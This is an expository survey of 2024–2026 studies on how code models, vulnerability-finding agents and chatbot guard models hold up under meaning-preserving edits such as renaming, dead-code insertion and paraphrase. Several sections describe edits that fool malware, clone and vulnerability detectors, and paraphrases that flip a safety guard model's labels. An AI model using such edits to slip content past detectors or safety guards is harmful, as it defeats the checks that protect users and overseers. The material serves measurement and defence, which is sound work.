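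## How current code and language models respond to semantics-preserving edits

Normalised and monotone classifiers withstand certain edits by design. Current language models were not designed this way, but they have learned from vast amounts of code and text that express the same things in many forms, so they could have become stable anyway. Tests from 2026 show that they mostly haven't on code, although some lose much less accuracy than older models. The evidence on paraphrased text is mixed.

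### Recognising programs that do the same job

A code clone detector decides whether two pieces of code do the same job. Developers use such detectors to find, for example, other copies of a buggy function. Unlike an authorship label, the correct label here depends only on what the code does, so rewriting either piece without changing what it does should never change the answer.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, tested 14 detectors after applying 51 kinds of edit to the second program in each pair. Ten had learned the task from labelled pairs, and the other four were general models that received both programs and a question. The programs came from BigCloneBench, a collection of Java methods, and from two collections of contest solutions, Google Code Jam and OJClone. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of clones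 that a detector finds with the share of its reported clones that are real.

| Detector | Kind | Code Jam, original | Code Jam, edited | OJClone, original | OJClone, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Trained | 94.1% | 19.9% | 99.7% | 52.9% |
| xASTNN | Trained | 92.9% | 15.7% | 99.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 99.2% | 73.2% | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General | 98.5% | 57.6% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
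| Jev | General | 99.8% | 91.4% | 93.6% | 92.5% |

In 25 cases, a trained detector scored above 90% on one of the unedited collections, and in 21 of those it lost at least ten points under the full set of edits. Xu and colleagues ran 1,165 of the edited contest programs and found no change in behaviour, so broken programs are unlikely to explain the drops.

On Google Code Jam, each general model lost less than every trained detector. But larger models were not reliably more robust. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, lost more on both contest collections than GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion, though the two models judged different samples of pairs. On BigCloneBench, three of the four general models scored only 30% to 41% before any edits.

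The type of edit mattered a great deal. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT lost 74 points when the edits inserted or removed redundant code, 29 when they replaced code with an equivalent, and 0.1 when they only reordered code. Reordering had little effect even though it changed 90% of the programs. In one program, renaming 15 identifiers made CodeBERT reject all 21 clone pairs it had previously recognised.

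Repeating an edit usually increased the damage, but the amount also depended on the kind of edit. When Xu and colleagues inserted redundant calculations into the Google Code Jam programs in four rounds, the trained detectors' median loss reached 70 points. After four rounds of inserting branches that never run, the loss was 48 points. Each kind of insertion made about 118 edits per program and more than quadrupled the code's length.

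Some of these errors occur because a detector reads only part of a long program. Among comparable edits on Google Code Jam, CodeBERT changed 15.8% of its correct clone answers when the edit pushed a program past the model's length limit, and 8.8% when the program still fit. The length limit therefore explains only part of the problem.

Even the choice between two ways of making the same edit affects which errors a test finds. Xu and colleagues converted for-loops in the same places into either while-loops or do-while loops. CodeBERT's F1 score on Google Code Jam fell by about one point in both cases. But of the pairs it newly misclassified after at least one conversion, only 38% were misclassified after both. Testing only one conversion would have measured the average loss correctly but missed many of the pairs that an adversary could exploit.

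A useless detector can also have a high F1 score. On BigCloneBench, the edits lowered the F1 score of ASTNN, another trained detector, only from 95.9% to 88.6%, even though it now labeled 98.6% of the non-clone pairs as clones. Its score stayed high because about four in five pairs in that test are clones.

### Comparing compiled programs

Security analysts often have only a program's machine code and compare its functions with known ones to find malware or vulnerable components. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm et al., 2026) tested six models for this task on 9,565 edited versions of 620 programs. It concludes that robustness depends heavily on how a model preprocesses code, on its architecture and on the features it uses.

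BinShot, a transformer from 2022, is vulnerable to edits that move blocks of instructions and adjust the jumps between them. It doesn't use the control-flow graph, which records the order in which the blocks can run. Gemini (not Google's model) and Genius are several years older but resist these edits better because they use this graph, which happens to stay the same when the blocks move. The dependence graph in the networks of Pei and colleagues is invariant in much the same way.

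Uhm and colleagues also chose some edits specifically to mislead a model. The most successful of these attacks made unrelated functions look similar every time, by adding fewer than 15 instructions on average. Limits on input length restrict such attacks, since some of the models can process only about 250 to 500 instructions or tokens of a function.

### What average accuracy can hide

Average accuracy can rise after an edit even though many right answers become wrong. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, found this with hardware assertions, rules engineers use to check chip designs. For example, an assertion might require x to equal y whenever signal a is on and b is off. Two code models wrote assertions for 295 assignments in 40 short designs.

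When Aditi replaced every name in the designs with a neutral one such as "id_000", the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose from 53.9% to 63.7%. The model corrected 60 wrong answers, but 31 of its 159 right answers became wrong. It always produced its most probable output, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. With only 40 designs, the rise in average accuracy could be due to chance. But under each of the three edits that Aditi tried, both models lost between 9.7% and 27.0% of their right answers. The loss was largest for both models when the edit only added redundant parentheses.

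DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was right both before and after the renaming on 128 of the 295 assignments. Its robust accuracy against an adversary who can rename things is therefore at most 43%, lower than either average.

A small example shows how the measures differ. A detector labels five functions as vulnerable or safe, first in their original form and then after each of two rewrites that don't change the correct label.

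| Function | Original | Rewrite A | Rewrite B | Same label throughout? | Right throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | No | No |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | No | No |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | No | No |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Share | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The detector gets only function 1 right in every version, so its robust accuracy is 20%. Plain accuracy doesn't show the harm the rewrites do, because it is 60% in every version. Consistency, which equals robustness if these are the only allowed edits, is only 40%, and half of that comes from function 5, which the detector always gets wrong.

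Testing a few random edits gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an untried edit might fool the detector on function 1 too. Xu and colleagues generated their edits without consulting the detectors, and Aditi applied fixed rules. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, describe the losses from their random edits as lower bounds for the same reason. A small loss in such a test therefore doesn't show that a model would withstand an adversary, but a large loss is good evidence that it wouldn't.

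### Finding vulnerabilities

Vulnerability detectors can also make the opposite mistake of keeping an answer that should change. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2024) found that six leading detectors could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions. The detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on an ordinary test set but only 43.4% on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, where guessing would give 50%.

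Risse and Böhme also asked whether training on edited code makes a detector robust. They used edits such as renaming a function, reordering its parameters or inserting code that never runs, and measured the average loss on two data sets.

| Training data | Accuracy lost on edited functions, CodeXGLUE | F1 lost on edited functions, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
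| Same edit as in the test | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| A different edit | 3.2 points | 5.9 points |

Training on one edit recovered about two thirds of the loss from that edit, but made the detectors slightly worse against other edits. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered part of the loss from the edit left out. The labels are also unreliable. Risse and Böhme checked 100 CodeXGLUE functions labelled vulnerable and could confirm only 68. This unreliability affects the absolute accuracy more than the comparison between rows.

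These detectors were trained on edits chosen in advance. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, instead trained CodeBERT against the most damaging small changes they could find to identifiers' vectors. They applied the same change to every occurrence of an identifier and left keywords unchanged. This raised standard accuracy at detecting defects from 62.1% to 66.0%, so training against worst-case changes doesn't have to lower accuracy. But the method covers only names, and it is a feature-space defence, because a slightly altered vector usually matches no real name.

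Language models are still vulnerable to semantics-preserving edits. *SoK* (2025) compared six of them with an older kind of transformer trained specifically to detect vulnerabilities. The specialised model was more accurate on unedited code, and accuracy and robustness were largely unrelated across the models. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), some edits improved detection by removing misleading cues. That study reports a boundary in robustness at about eight billion parameters, but concludes that neither greater size nor better reasoning is enough to make a detector robust.

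The strongest current systems are agents, which can search a whole codebase, run programs and revise their ideas over many steps. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability, which is not a classification task. They edited C and C++ projects in 21 ways that developers often do, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, with models as recent as Claude Mythos 5.2, the mean success rate fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. Six edits common in earlier robustness tests, such as inserting dead code, lowered it to 26.9%.

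More computation helped only a little. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 63% of the time on the original code, but its success rate on edited code levelled off at about 42%, even with four times the usual budget. Zhu and colleagues also told the agent which edit they had made and let it rewrite the code before starting the analysis. Its success rate then rose by 25.9 percentage points on average for the edits from earlier tests, but by only 3.5 points for the developers' edits. Apparently, the agent could roughly normalise the code when an edit left an obvious pattern, but not when the result looked like ordinary code.

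Zhu and colleagues' choice of tasks may exaggerate the loss, because they kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. An agent's success varies between versions of a project, so other versions would tend to look harder than the one used to select the tasks. That would also help explain why success fell when they made four of the edits in the opposite direction.

Agents that repair bugs seem less sensitive to these edits than agents that look for vulnerabilities. Mahmud and colleagues tested two agent programs, each with four models, on 54 reported bugs from two benchmarks. Random edits to the surrounding code lowered the success rate by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in only six of the 16 combinations of agent program, model and benchmark. One reason may be that the repair agents started with a description of the bug,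 while the agents looking for vulnerabilities had only the code.

Newer or more capable models weren't consistently more stable here either. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate sometimes fell more than those of weaker models, and Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models with one agent program and the most fragile with the other. The edits also made agents use up to 23% more tokens, even where they solved nearly as many bugs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict a program's output. Most did slightly worse after changes to the programs or their inputs, but GPT-5.2 did substantially worse.

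### Paraphrased text

Text can't be run and tested like code, so a person or, increasingly, a language model must judge whether a paraphrase preserves the meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) studies guard models, which label a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. One language model paraphrases each answer, and another discards paraphrases that it classifies as changing the meaning. The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one remaining paraphrase gets a different label from the original.

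The flip rate comes closer to a worst-case measure than average accuracy does, but it depends on the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 2% chance of changing the label, the flip rate is about 18% with ten paraphrases per answer and 64% with 50. A guard model that labels everything safe also has a perfect flip rate of zero.

Errors by the judge can make the guard model look more or less robust than it is. Accepting paraphrases that change the meaning makes the guard model look more fragile, just as a weak test suite does for malware detectors. Rejecting unusual wordings that keep the meaning can make it look more robust, because those wordings may be the most likely to fool it.

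Evidence is mixed on whether larger language models are more stable under paraphrase. *RoParQ* (2025) tested paraphrased questions and found that consistency generally rises with size, although training a smaller model for consistency could make it as consistent as much larger ones. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) tested reworded reasoning problems and found that larger models were less stable than smaller ones in the same family. For example, Qwen3-235B was less stable than a smaller Qwen3 model. The effect of size may depend on the type of edit. The two studies used different tasks and edits, and in the second, moving a problem into a business or academic setting hardly affected most models, while reordering its facts made some of them considerably worse.

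Rewording the instructions can change a label too. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to rate how exposed job tasks are to automation. Under three paraphrases of the instructions, the model's answer on whether a task is exposed stayed the same in 84% to 89% of cases, and 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level on the exposure scale. A developer who writes the instructions can keep them fixed, so this instability matters less for security than instability under changes to the text being classified.

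All these figures probably understate what an adversary could do. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose paraphrases for variety and faithfulness to the original, and rarely look for the wordings that cause the most errors. Jones and colleagues computed exact robust accuracy for misspelt words, but nobody can do this for paraphrases because there is no list of every way to paraphrase a sentence.
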